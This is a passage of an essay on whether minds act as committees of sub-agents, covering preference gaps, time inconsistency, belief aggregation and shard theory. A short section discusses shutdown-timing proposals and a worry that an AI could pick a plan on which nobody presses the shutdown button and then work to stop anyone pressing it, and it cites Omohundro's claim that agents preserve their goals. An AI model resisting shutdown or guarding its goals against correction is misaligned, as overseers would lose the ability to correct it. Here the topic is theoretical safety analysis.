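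Wentworth extends this to preferences that depend on the past. Suppose I prefer New York to Boston when I come from Washington, but Boston to New York when I come from Philadelphia. If we count "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as separate options, my preferences no longer conflict, and a committee can represent them. Financial markets are his main example. The traders' wealth changes as they trade, so the market as a whole may hold different assets when the same prices return, and no single utility function describes it.

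Wentworth hypothesises from this that people behave roughly like committees of utility maximisers. If we could work out the preferences embedded in a complete map of a brain's connections, he would bet on finding several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than one.

The mathematics gives this bet little support. We know from Owen's preferences only that he ranks the restaurant above the junior post and has gaps between the canteen and each of the others. Five different complete rankings agree with that, counting ties, and a committee with one member for each of the five would choose exactly as his two parts do. A committee, like a utility function, is an as-if description, so Owen might have no parts at all. Perhaps he has never worked out how much Sunday lunch with his parents is worth compared with a promotion, and keeps whatever job he has until he does.

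Splitting options according to their history makes the evidence even weaker. Nina's cycle among the takeaway, the film and the party disappears if "the takeaway, after turning down the film" counts as a different option from "the takeaway, after turning down the party". If we can always split options until a committee fits, we learn little about the mind from finding one that does.

Wentworth has a reply to the charge that his committee is only a description. He conjectures that evolution can rearrange a mind made of consistent parts without making it waste resources, whereas most changes to any other kind of mind would introduce preference cycles. That would be a reason to expect real parts in evolved minds, but we would have to study brains to test this claim about how they evolved.

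Committees with vetoes also have more gaps than people seem to have. Wang makes a related point about AI systems that rule out an option only when another is at least as good for every objective and better for some. Such a system can't choose between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect. If a person's liking for cake had a veto, she would be stuck in the same way. (An agent that adds up its parts' scores never has gaps, so it can't recognise a hard choice.) One reader of Wentworth's essay suggested that only parts strong enough to block a particular decision have a veto over it. This is more realistic, but what makes a part strong enough may depend on the weights that the vetoes were supposed to replace.

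### Would the parts give up their vetoes?

Four years after he defended the committee, Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, had persuaded him that its members would do better if they agreed in advance to give up some of their vetoes. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain the argument with two people who share a pizza. These are their scores for three of the toppings:

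| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they may never get the chance to swap one directly for the other. In a simplified version of the original example, they have a 50% chance of having mushroom and being offered anchovy for it, and a 50% chance of having anchovy and being offered pepperoni. Swapping mushroom for anchovy would give David 2 points and take 1 from John, so John vetoes it. Swapping anchovy for pepperoni would take 1 point from David and give John 2, so David vetoes it.

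Before David and John know which swap they will face, they could agree to accept either. Each would have an even chance of gaining 2 points or losing 1, an average gain of half a point. Together they would rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so a single utility function would describe their joint choices. Because each expects to gain on his own scale, nobody has to compare David's points with John's.

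If one swap is more likely than the other, this agreement may leave one of them worse off on average. Suppose the swap from anchovy to pepperoni has a 75% chance of coming up. David would then lose a quarter of a point on average, so he wouldn't agree. But they could draw lots beforehand, giving David only a one-in-three chance of having to give up his veto. The chance that they make that swap would fall to 25%, the same as for the other swap, and each would gain a quarter of a point on average.

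Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works generally. Suppose the whole prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of these and a third. The parts can then arrange a lottery that raises the chance of the better option, lowers the chance of the worse one, and keeps the chance of the third the same. As long as any such gaps remain, the parts could all do better by agreeing to close them. Once they have closed them all, one utility function describes the whole.

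Owen's gaps are of this kind. When he moves from the junior post to the canteen, his career part loses 2 points and his family part gains 3. When he moves from the canteen to the restaurant, his career part gains 3 and his family part loses 2. If he were equally likely to face either move, each part would gain half a point on average by agreeing to accept both.

The argument assumes a lot about the parts, and Wentworth and Lorell present it as a sketch rather than a rigorous proof. The parts have to foresee what offers might come and roughly agree on how likely they are. If David and John disagree about the likelihoods, there may be no lottery that appeals to both, although they might be able to bet on their disagreement instead. The parts also have to settle on one of the possible agreements, and bargaining can break down. They then have to keep the agreement even when one of them comes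 to regret it, for example when David ends up holding an anchovy pizza and wants his veto back.

Two people can sign a contract, but it is less clear what would make Owen's parts keep an agreement. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or evolution could set an agent's preferences in advance, so that the parts wouldn't have to plan or keep promises. This matters most if the parts are bare drives such as hunger, which can't foresee offers or make promises. Evolution might still have given an animal some of the benefits of an agreement. The hungry and thirsty mice satisfied both needs over a session without any agreement between the two drives.

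Markets provide a rough test. Most economists deny that a single utility function describes most real markets. But if Wentworth and Lorell are right, someone could earn a share of the gains by arranging the missing contracts, so they ask economists, "If there's no representative agent, then why ain't you rich yet?" One possible answer is that their conditions often fail, because traders disagree about the future and contracts cost money to design and sell. If gaps persist among traders who can sign contracts and go to court, they could also persist among the parts of a mind.

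### Avoiding losses without closing the gaps

The contracting argument is one of several attempts to show that gaps leave an agent worse off. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems" for the claim that an agent whose choices don't fit expected-utility maximisation is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley argues that no theorem proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, establishes which preferences fit a utility function, but not what happens to an agent whose preferences don't fit one. Another often-cited theorem does deal with dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

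Several readers objected that the theorems plainly exist and that completeness is a reasonable assumption. That is partly a dispute about the word "coherence". The more important question is whether an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself. Thornley offers a simple policy under which the agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Owen can leave the restaurant for the canteen, but he will then refuse the junior post. He can follow this policy without acting against his preferences, because he doesn't prefer the junior post to the canteen.

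Thornley also finds a fault in Wentworth's original committee. Suppose the canteen's owner is about to open a restaurant in the city and will offer better posts there, but only to his canteen staff. Such a post is worth 4 to Owen's career part and 2 to his family part. His career part vetoes the move to the canteen, so the same veto rule that protects him from ending up worse off keeps him in a job that both parts rank below the restaurant post.

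The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with an argument that would rule out Thornley's policy. He holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still available. Once Owen is at the canteen, he can no longer take the restaurant job, so the fact that he turned it down can't make taking the junior post irrational. Gustafsson concludes that Owen's mistake must have been leaving the restaurant, and uses this to construct a money pump that agents with gaps in their preferences can't escape. Thornley replies that even if Gustafsson were right about rationality, his argument would be a poor guide to what capable agents will do, since they have a good reason to take past options into account. This reply is convincing for an agent that remembers what it has turned down. But memory has a downside, as one of Thornley's readers pointed out, and a mind whose drives respond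 only to their current situation can't follow the policy.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this approach into a rule for choosing among whole plans. Roughly, the agent discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, picks freely among the rest, and doesn't later switch to something it has already ruled out. Petersen proves that an agent whose preferences contain no cycles will never follow a dominated plan under this rule, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

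Suppose again that Owen has an even chance of holding the junior post with an offer from the canteen, or of working at the canteen with an offer from the restaurant. He has four plans, with these average scores:

| | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 1 | 1.5 |
| Accept either offer | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept only the restaurant's offer | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Accept only the canteen's offer | 0 | 3 |

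The vetoes would make Owen refuse whichever offer he gets, and that plan is worse for both parts of him than accepting whichever he gets. Petersen's rule discards it and allows the other three plans. So even without any bargaining between his parts, Owen can get the gain that Wentworth and Lorell expected from a contract, but he has to consider both offers before he knows which one he will get.

In a comment on Petersen's essay, Wentworth replied that this only closes the gaps at the beginning instead of later. Once Owen has picked a plan, he acts as if his preferences were complete. If he plans to accept either offer, he behaves like someone who ranks the restaurant first, the canteen second and the junior post last. If he plans to accept only the restaurant's offer, he behaves as if he had only a career part.

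Petersen distinguishes between what an agent's preferences permit and what it happens to choose. He describes a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. Similarly, if Owen's preferences permit three plans, following one of them doesn't show that he ranked it above the others.

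Wentworth and Petersen both seem to be right, but about different things. Wentworth describes how Owen will behave while he follows a plan, and someone watching him then might see no sign of a gap. Petersen describes what Owen was willing to do before he settled on the plan, which we would need to know to predict what he would do if he started again.

The difference matters in practice for AI. Thornley has proposed building AI systems with a preference gap between being shut down sooner and later, so that they wouldn't give anything up to influence the timing. Wentworth worried that a system using Petersen's rule might pick a plan on which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then work to stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen accepted that his rule alone wouldn't prevent this, and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal would have to.

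Offers that an agent never imagined cause a further problem. Suppose Owen leaves the restaurant for the canteen, expecting to stay for good, and is then offered the junior post. He has to refuse it because he turned down something better, even though he has no preference between the junior post and the canteen. An unexpected offer can therefore take away some of the freedom that the gaps in his preferences gave him.

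Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. Suppose the options divide into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. The agent will then always remain free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups. But the assumption about groups doesn't fit a committee with vetoes very well. Both of Owen's parts might rank unemployment below the restaurant and below the canteen. He could then compare unemployment with either job but couldn't compare the jobs with each other, so his options wouldn't divide into groups as the proof requires.

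Another of Petersen's results does apply to Owen. He stays free to choose among jobs he can't compare as long as none of them is worse than some other job that has come up. If the restaurant and the canteen are still the best of their kinds he has come across, he can take either, however many other offers he has turned down.

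## Why would a mind with consistent parts reverse its own plans?

Unlike Owen's career and family parts, two parts could agree about what is worth having and disagree only about how long to wait for it. That disagreement alone can make the whole mind abandon its own plans. Economists call it time inconsistency when someone reverses his own plan without having learned anything new.

Most people value a reward less the later it comes, which economists call discounting. Someone who applies the same discount factor to every step of delay, as the learning agents did, never reverses his plans. If Owen's discount factor is 0.9 a month, an extra month's wait always reduces a reward's value to him by 10%, whether the wait starts today or next year.

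Suppose the restaurant owes Owen some time off, and he can take 10 hours this month or 13 next month. He has an impatient part with a discount factor of 0.5 and a patient part with a discount factor of 0.9. Each part gives an hour off one point before discounting, and Owen chooses the option with the higher average score.

| | 10 hours now | 13 hours in one month | 10 hours in ten months | 13 hours in eleven months |
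|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient part | 10 | 6.5 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Patient part | 10 | 11.7 | 3.49 | 4.08 |
| Average | 10 | 9.1 | 1.75 | 2.04 |

Owen takes the 10 hours now, but if the same choice is ten months away, he plans to wait for the 13. He sticks to that plan until the 10 hours are only a month away, then drops it. Neither part's preference changes. The impatient part always prefers the 10 hours, but from ten months away it values both options so little that it hardly affects the average. As the date approaches, its scores grow much faster than the patient part's.

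### Why a compromise rate doesn't help

Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that Owen's case is typical. If parts value the rewards themselves alike but discount them at different rates, any weighted sum of their valuations that gives weight to at least two of those rates will lead to reversals of this kind. The whole is present-biased, meaning it becomes less patient as rewards get closer.

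The main theorem in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) covers other ways of combining the parts into one utility function. If the parts' discount factors differ, the whole can be time consistent only if one part makes all the decisions or the whole sometimes goes against a preference that all the parts share. Voting doesn't help either, because when no majority of the parts has the same discount factor, majorities can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

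Owen could avoid reversing his plans by using a discount factor of 0.7, halfway between his parts, for every month of delay, but he would then refuse some changes that both parts want. This problem doesn't arise when he only compares single rewards. Suppose, however, that the restaurant offers him 5 more hours off this month, 15 fewer next month and 11 more the month after. The change is worth 5 − 7.5 + 2.75 = 0.25 to the impatient part and 5 − 13.5 + 8.91 = 0.41 to the patient part, so both want it. With the compromise factor it is worth 5 − 10.5 + 5.39 = −0.11, so Owen turns it down. Jackson and Yariv show that a single discount factor always leads to some refusal like this unless it matches that of one of the parts.

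A decision maker with several "personalities" can be time consistent, even if no personality dictates its choices. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Time Preferences* concludes that such a decision maker must be inconsistent, but Millner and Heal's *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016) points out that the theorem assumes the whole judges the future in the same way at every date. Owen could keep his plan if the patient part's weight rose by the right amount each month, reaching 99.7% after ten months. This amounts to always scoring his options as they looked on the day he made the plan, but the contest model doesn't guarantee that a mind will do this.

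### What reversals tell us about parts

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, put people in the position of the whole. Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to three members of a group. The researchers assigned the members different discount factors, and usually did the discounting for the subjects. In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second 0.9, and the third member's payment never changed. The payments were, in experimental cents:

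| | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sooner reward | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| Later reward | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| Sooner reward, one step further away | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| Later reward, one step further away | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

Someone who always picks the larger total will choose the sooner reward in the first case and the later reward in the second. More than a third of the subjects did this. Across all the choices designed to test for reversals, 75% of subjects were present-biased and only one subject was time consistent. About a third of the subjects chose as if they cared only about totals, while the others also tried to avoid inequality.

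The subjects had reason to take their decisions seriously, because each choice determined what somebody else in the room earned. But nobody had to wait for a reward or resist one. The experiment therefore shows that present bias can come from an ordinary way of combining preferences, without any weakness of will. It doesn't show that people's impatience in their own lives comes from having parts that discount at different rates.

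An undivided mind could also give Owen's answers. Suppose he has no parts and doesn't mind waiting, but worries that the restaurant will break its promise. He thinks such promises have either a 50% or a 90% chance of surviving each month, and considers the two equally likely. His average for each option is then the same as in the first table. Jackson and Yariv mention earlier work that derived a similar pattern of discounting from uncertainty about risk.

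These two versions of Owen will act differently later. If the restaurant still hasn't broken its promise after ten months, the undivided Owen will be 99.7% sure that it is the more reliable kind and will wait for his 13 hours as planned, while the Owen with two parts will take the 10 hours. A researcher who asks Owen about near and distant rewards on a single day can't tell which version he is, and would have to come back ten months later to see what he does.

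### A planner and its doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, instead divide a person into a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, who each control spending for one period and care only about that period. If Owen has £900 to last three weeks, the first week's doer would like to spend it all that week. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed the 1981 version of this model when it explained Thaler's Nobel prize in economics.

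Only the doers spend, but the planner can influence them in two ways. It can limit their options with a rule, for example by having Owen leave £600 with his mother and collect £300 a week. It can also change what they enjoy, for example by making Owen feel guilty about spending. Guilt makes him stop sooner, but he also gets less pleasure from what he does buy. A rule doesn't reduce his pleasure in this way, but it is less flexible, so Owen may be unable to get his money if his boiler breaks.

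Shefrin and Thaler compare this with a bank whose owner hires someone to approve loans. The owner can make the employee follow a formula, or let him use his judgement and give him an incentive to use it well. People use both methods on themselves. Some college basketball players who had already signed professional contracts asked for a $10,000 bonus payable as soon as they graduated, so that finishing their degree would bring an immediate reward. Many savers used Christmas clubs, which for years paid no interest. Joining one makes sense if a saver wants to keep the money from his later self, but is puzzling if fewer options can never help a person.

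Favoring the planner in this model needs a justification. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner, but at dinner time prefers meat. If he shops at three, it isn't obvious that he should buy fish. They argue that committing himself in advance is rational only if his earlier preference is in some sense the right one. It is easier to believe that the earlier preference is right when a man knows he always orders too much once he smells the food in a restaurant.

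The planner is also a kind of ruler, even though it has to work through the doers. Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences, so they don't have to explain where the planner comes from. But anyone who accepts that the mind has no ruler must explain how far-sighted behaviour can arise without one.

### Ainslie's personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains self-control without assuming a planner in the mind. In his account, different motives are strongest at different times, and a plan made under one has to allow for those that come later. A review of his book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a drinker who plans in the morning to work in the evening, then ruins the plan by drinking in the afternoon. The morning's motive can't directly control the afternoon's, so the plan has to include something that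 will make not drinking more attractive then.

Ainslie starts from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first steps of delay and more slowly after that. In a simple version, a reward's value is its amount divided by (1 + delay). Jackson and Yariv show that a group whose members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would discount in exactly this way. Ainslie applies the curve to the person without deriving it from parts that each discount at a constant rate.

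Suppose the drinker's afternoon drink is worth 5.5 and an evening's work is worth 10, one step later. In the afternoon, the drink is worth 5.5 and the work only 5, so he drinks. But suppose he will face the same choice again five and ten steps from now, and treats all three as a single decision:

| | Now | Five steps later | Ten steps later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink each time | 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 6.92 |
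| Work each time | 5 | 1.43 | 0.83 | 7.26 |

The drinker favours work when he considers the choices together. Monterosso and Ainslie call this choice bundling in *The behavioral economics of will in recovery from addiction*. A personal rule, such as never drinking before six, makes today's choice evidence of how he will choose on other days. If he breaks the rule this afternoon, he can no longer count on keeping it tomorrow, so he risks losing the benefit of many sober evenings for one drink.

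Bundling wouldn't help someone with a constant discount factor, because if he preferred the drink once, he would prefer it every time. It can help Owen, whose average behaves more like a hyperbola. If he gets a choice between 10 hours off and a later 13 every five months, he will wait if he groups four choices (15.90 for waiting against 15.89), but not if he groups three. The patient part discounts the distant choices much less than the impatient part does, so including them gives the patient part more influence over the decision.

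The drinker's rule works only if he believes that today's choice will affect the later ones. Working this afternoon is worth 0.5 less to him than drinking. Working instead of drinking on both later occasions is worth about 0.85 to him now. If he expects to act the same way on both, staying sober today is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that he will stay sober then by more than 59 percentage points.

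This condition is hard to meet. If he is confident that he will keep the rule tomorrow whatever he does today, one drink seems harmless. But if he has broken the rule so often that he expects to drink tomorrow anyway, staying sober today gains him little. An excuse that won't come up again, such as a birthday, also weakens the link between today's choice and later ones. A rule against drinking before six is easier to defend than a resolution to drink less, because it is clearer when he has broken it.

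Shefrin and Thaler also discuss Ainslie's idea, which they describe as a bet that a person makes with himself. They suggest that a single lapse really can threaten the whole routine, because restraint gets easier with practice and the habit is easily broken. But they treat the bet as one more technique for the planner, so we can't use the fact that people follow personal rules to determine whether they have a planner.

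If Ainslie is right, some of a person's coherence results from the contest among his motives, because a long-term motive needs something like coherent preferences to win. *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* argues that an intention must be stable to prevail for long, and that stability requires comparable values, transitive preferences, and choices that don't change with the context. A drinker who replaces his rule every afternoon will have little reason to follow the latest one when he wants a drink.

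Ainslie (2012), in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, admits that his theory goes beyond documented fact and common sense. People sometimes talk about arguing with themselves, but they mostly experience themselves as one person. He also says that bundling, if it is central to forming intentions, has had "amazingly little recognition".

### Is there an impatient system in the brain?

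In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose between smaller rewards sooner and larger rewards later. Some areas strongly linked to the dopamine system, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the rewards was available that day. Areas of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and relatively more active when people chose to wait. The researchers concluded that an impatient system competes with a more patient one.

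Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007) by offering people $20 immediately or a larger amount later. If the ventral striatum belonged to an impatient system, its response to the later reward should have fallen faster with delay than the value implied by the person's choices. Instead, the two fell at about the same rate, which was steep in impatient people and gentle in patient ones. This suggests another explanation for McClure's result. People value immediate rewards more highly, so an area that tracks value would respond more strongly to them even if it didn't discount delayed rewards more steeply than the person's choices did.

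But a single value signal doesn't rule out competing parts. Owen's average is a single number too, and it combines two parts that never agree about waiting. To find such parts, researchers would have to look at what contributes to the signal. Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel did something similar in a 2009 study of dieters. A value signal in the prefrontal cortex reflected how tasty foods were and, in dieters with good self-control, how healthy the foods were as well. Another prefrontal area, which was more active when dieters controlled themselves, seemed to adjust this signal. Jan Peters and Christian Büchel's 2011 review, *The neural mechanisms of inter-temporal decision-making*, likewise explains differences in patience by valuation, control and imagining the future, rather than by one impatient system and one patient system.

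Many of these experiments have a further problem because they use money. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) explain in *Measuring Time Preferences* that choices between money sooner and money later depend partly on things other than a person's attitude to time. Someone who gets $20 in a scanner doesn't usually spend it there. She may also take the immediate payment because her rent is due or because she doubts the researchers will remember to send the larger one later.

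## Can the balance among the parts stay fixed?

Owen would have kept his plan about time off if his patient part's weight had risen by the right amount each month. The weights in Harsanyi's weighted sum can stay the same, but he assumed that the parts agree about how likely things are. If they disagree, a mind with fixed weights may refuse something that every part wants.

### Parts that disagree about the facts

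Suppose Owen is thinking of opening a café. His career part is 90% sure that it would succeed, and his family part is 90% sure that it would fail. If it succeeds, he will work every evening. If it fails, he will go back to his parents' village and take the canteen job. Each part assigns a value of 0 to not opening it.

| | Café succeeds | Café fails | Average, by the part's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
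| Career part | 2 | −4 | 1.4 |
| Family part | −4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Sum | −2 | −2 | |

Both parts want Owen to open the café. But with equal weights, the sum is −2 whether the café succeeds or fails, so the whole will refuse, however likely it thinks success is.

The whole can agree with its parts only if its values and its beliefs both favour the same part. It would open the café if, for example, the career part had 80% of the weight and the whole thought success 80% likely. If each part stood to lose 17 instead of 4, both would still want the café, since each would expect to gain 0.1 on average. But the whole would agree only if one part had more than 99% of the weight and the whole shared that part's beliefs almost exactly, which is very close to letting that part decide everything.

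*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that a group must take its beliefs from a single member if it meets three conditions: it forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, it adopts any belief they all share, and it never picks an option when another would be better for everyone.

Mongin (1995) reached a similar conclusion in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* by starting from the parts' preferences. According to his summary in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, fairly weak versions of the rule that the whole must follow its parts when they all agree make one part a dictator. A stronger version leads to a contradiction unless the parts have identical beliefs or identical values. These results depend on technical assumptions, and he notes that some exceptions appear without them.

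Perhaps the whole shouldn't always follow its parts when they agree. Owen's parts agree about the café only because they disagree about what will happen to it, and they can't both be right. Mongin (2016) calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that a group has no good reason to follow it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that the impossibility disappears if the whole has to follow its parts only when their agreement rests on shared beliefs. The whole can then average both the parts' values and their probabilities.

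Averaging probabilities can make a group's decisions inconsistent when it learns something new. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel, each 85% sure of winning. The first could win because he is stronger. The second could win because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. Averaging their beliefs puts these three possibilities at 50%, 10% and 40%. They then learn that the second man has no better weapon. Ruling out the 40% should leave the group 83% sure that the first man would win. But if each man updates his own beliefs and the group averages the results, it is only 72% sure. Under the group's values, a duel scores 0.08 at 83% and −0.19 at 72%, so the group turns down a duel it would have accepted if it had updated its earlier averaged beliefs.

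To fix this, Dietrich multiplies the men's probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This puts the first man's chance at 80% whether the group combines the beliefs before or after the news. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group can both maximise expected utility and update its beliefs properly only if it adds values and multiplies beliefs in this way. The weights can then stay fixed, but the whole will sometimes overrule parts that all agree. For instance, before the news it refuses the duel that both men want.

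### More influence for the part that predicts well

A mind could instead follow its parts when they agree and let their weights change. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who choose in advance how a machine will act for both of them. They want an efficient policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Critch proves that after each observation, such a policy must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to the observation.

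Suppose Owen's career part and family part each start with a weight of 0.5. The career part puts the chance of rain at 0.9, and the family part puts it at 0.3. If it rains, multiplying each part's weight by the probability it gave to rain yields 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the parts make the same forecasts the next day and it stays dry, the products are 0.075 and 0.175, and the weights become 0.3 and 0.7.

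A good weather forecast gives a part more say over Owen's career, which may seem odd. Critch explains why with the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet, although neither cares about the colour.

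No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Below one-third, Bob always gets the whole cake, and above two-thirds, Alice does. To carry out the bet, the robot must change the weights according to the cake's colour. Alice thinks a red cake is nine times as likely as Bob does, so when they choose the policy, what happens to a red cake matters nine times as much to her expectation as to his. When the robot sees red, it therefore gives her interests nine times the weight of his.

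Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the parties have the same beliefs, because the weights don't change when the parties predict equally well. The same arithmetic describes the undivided Owen, who grew surer each month that the restaurant would keep its promise. But Owen only learned a fact, while here the whole also changes how much it cares about each goal. Critch suggests that if a person were such a mixture, the shift might feel to her like "finding an answer" to a moral question.

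Whether her values are stable then depends on how we describe them. She follows one policy throughout, and it determines in advance how the weights will move. But anyone who met her before and after a wet month might think her goals had changed.

Critch's theorem describes the best bargains available, so it isn't evidence that minds make them. It also doesn't determine the starting weights, and Critch points out that serving only one party is efficient too. The parties must know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they may gain by lying about what they believe or want. Critch and Russell (2017) extend the result to more than two parties in *Servant of Many Masters*, and add that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after it has settled their bets, even though Bob, for example, would rather split the cake once it turns out to be red.

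### Parts that grow with reward

A part can also gain influence without bargaining. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when reward follows it, so if one part of a mind produced the action, the reward may strengthen that part.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI researchers, propose that human values form in this way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles at her. The smile activates her brain's reward centre, and her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events she has what Pope and Turner call a shard, which influences her decisions in certain situations. This shard inclines her to see her friends when she has a free evening, but has little effect while she is filling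 in a tax form. The theory implies that reward leads her to value her friends themselves.

A toy model, which isn't part of shard theory, illustrates how luck could then set the balance. Suppose Owen's career and family parts each start with one unit of strength. Every evening one of them decides what he does, with a chance proportional to its strength. The evening always goes well, which adds one unit to the part that decided. If the career part decides the first evening, it has a two-in-three chance of deciding the second. After ten evenings, every split between the parts is equally likely, from all ten evenings for career to all ten for family. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Over the years the career part's share of the strength settles toward a fixed value, which can be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

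So the balance can become steady even though nothing steered it towards that level. This is close to Nietzsche's idea that chance feeds some drives and starves others. But if the career part's evenings go well more often than the family part's, the career part's share keeps growing towards 100%.

It is well established that reward can strengthen behaviour, but the claim that human values consist of shards is a conjecture. *Shard Theory*, a page on the online rationality and AI forum LessWrong, makes the further conjecture that sophisticated shards might negotiate with one another. This might explain why people act against their better judgement and why moral reflection sometimes changes their values.

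The theory's main weakness is that nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to find one in a brain or a neural network. Its supporters also speak of shards "bidding" for plans, but they don't specify how a mind combines the bids.

Another objection comes from twin studies, which find that people partly inherit many of their attitudes, including political ones. This seems odd if values come from each person's history of rewards. A supporter of the theory can reply that genes affect what people find rewarding and how fast they learn, but don't encode anything as specific as a political opinion. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the same reply could explain almost any inherited difference.

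Critics also doubt that a learner would come to value only the things that happened to bring reward. Friends bring reward in some situations and food does in others, but a part that aimed at reward itself would have some success in all of them. Training might therefore strengthen that part more than any other. This probably depends on whether such a part exists early enough for reward to strengthen it.

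### Who guards the mixture?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable agent will usually try to preserve its goals. For example, a collector who loves books will refuse a treatment that would make her enjoy burning them, because she judges the treatment by her current goals, and burning books is terrible by those goals.

If Owen is a mixture of two parts, his career part and his family part each have this kind of reason to protect their own goals. But neither part wants to keep the weights equal, because each would do better with more weight. So it isn't obvious that anything in Owen will protect the mixture.

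Suppose he is choosing again between the restaurant and the canteen. The restaurant is worth 3 points to his career part and 1 to his family part, and the canteen is worth 0 to his career part and 3 to his family part. With equal weights, he prefers the restaurant by 4 points to 3. His parents invite him to stay for a month, and he knows the visit would raise his family part's weight to 80%. He would then choose the canteen. His family part would gain 2 points and his career part would lose 3. If he decides about the visit by adding up his parts' scores, he will decline the invitation.

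This protects the balance even though neither part aims to. It works whenever the parts' scores add up in this way, because the present weights already pick the option with the highest total, so changing them can't lead to a higher one. Vetoes also protect the balance, because any transfer takes weight from one of the parts, and that part will block the transfer if it expects to lose by it.

Majority voting gives no such protection. Suppose Nina's three drives, hunger, rest and company, vote on how to divide 100 points of weight, and each wants as much as it can get. Rest and company can outvote hunger and take 50 each. Hunger can then offer company 60 and keep 40, which leaves rest with nothing. Rest can respond by offering hunger an even split. No division is stable, because some pair of drives can always get more by voting for a different one.

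The balance is also vulnerable if one part at a time controls what Owen does, as the process with the most clout does in Dennett's account. If his family part happens to be in control on a Sunday evening, he might accept the invitation before his career part has any influence. Schelling's smoker does something similar when he destroys his cigarettes while the part of him that wants to quit is in control.

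A part that can plan might also use learning against its rivals. If Owen's career part signs him up for extra shifts every Sunday, his family part will have few chances to reward him, and it may weaken without open conflict. A bare drive can't plan such a move or foresee one. Hunger does nothing to stop Owen from taking a pill that reduces his appetite. Omohundro's argument therefore applies to sub-agents that can predict how they will change, and a mind made only of drives might have nothing that guards its goals.

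An agent can protect its goals without keeping the weights of its parts fixed. If Owen's parts had made Critch's bargain, he would have no reason to resist when a wet week shifted weight to the part that had forecast better, because the shift would be part of the policy he was protecting.

### Which parts gain by belonging?

So far we have assumed that the parts belong together. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when each part does better inside a whole than alone. They represent each part as a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the part expects and favours. When an outcome occurs, the part's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

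The whole combines its parts by weighted multiplication:

*P*(outcome) = *P*₁(outcome)^β₁ × *P*₂(outcome)^β₂ × … ÷ *Z*

where β₁, β₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, and dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two equal weights, this is the method that Dietrich used for the duellists' beliefs. A part gains from belonging if its average score is better when outcomes follow the whole's distribution than when they follow its own.

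Suppose Nina's hunger and company both strongly favour dinner with friends but differ about the alternatives.

| | Dinner with friends | Takeaway alone | Party without food | Hunger's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
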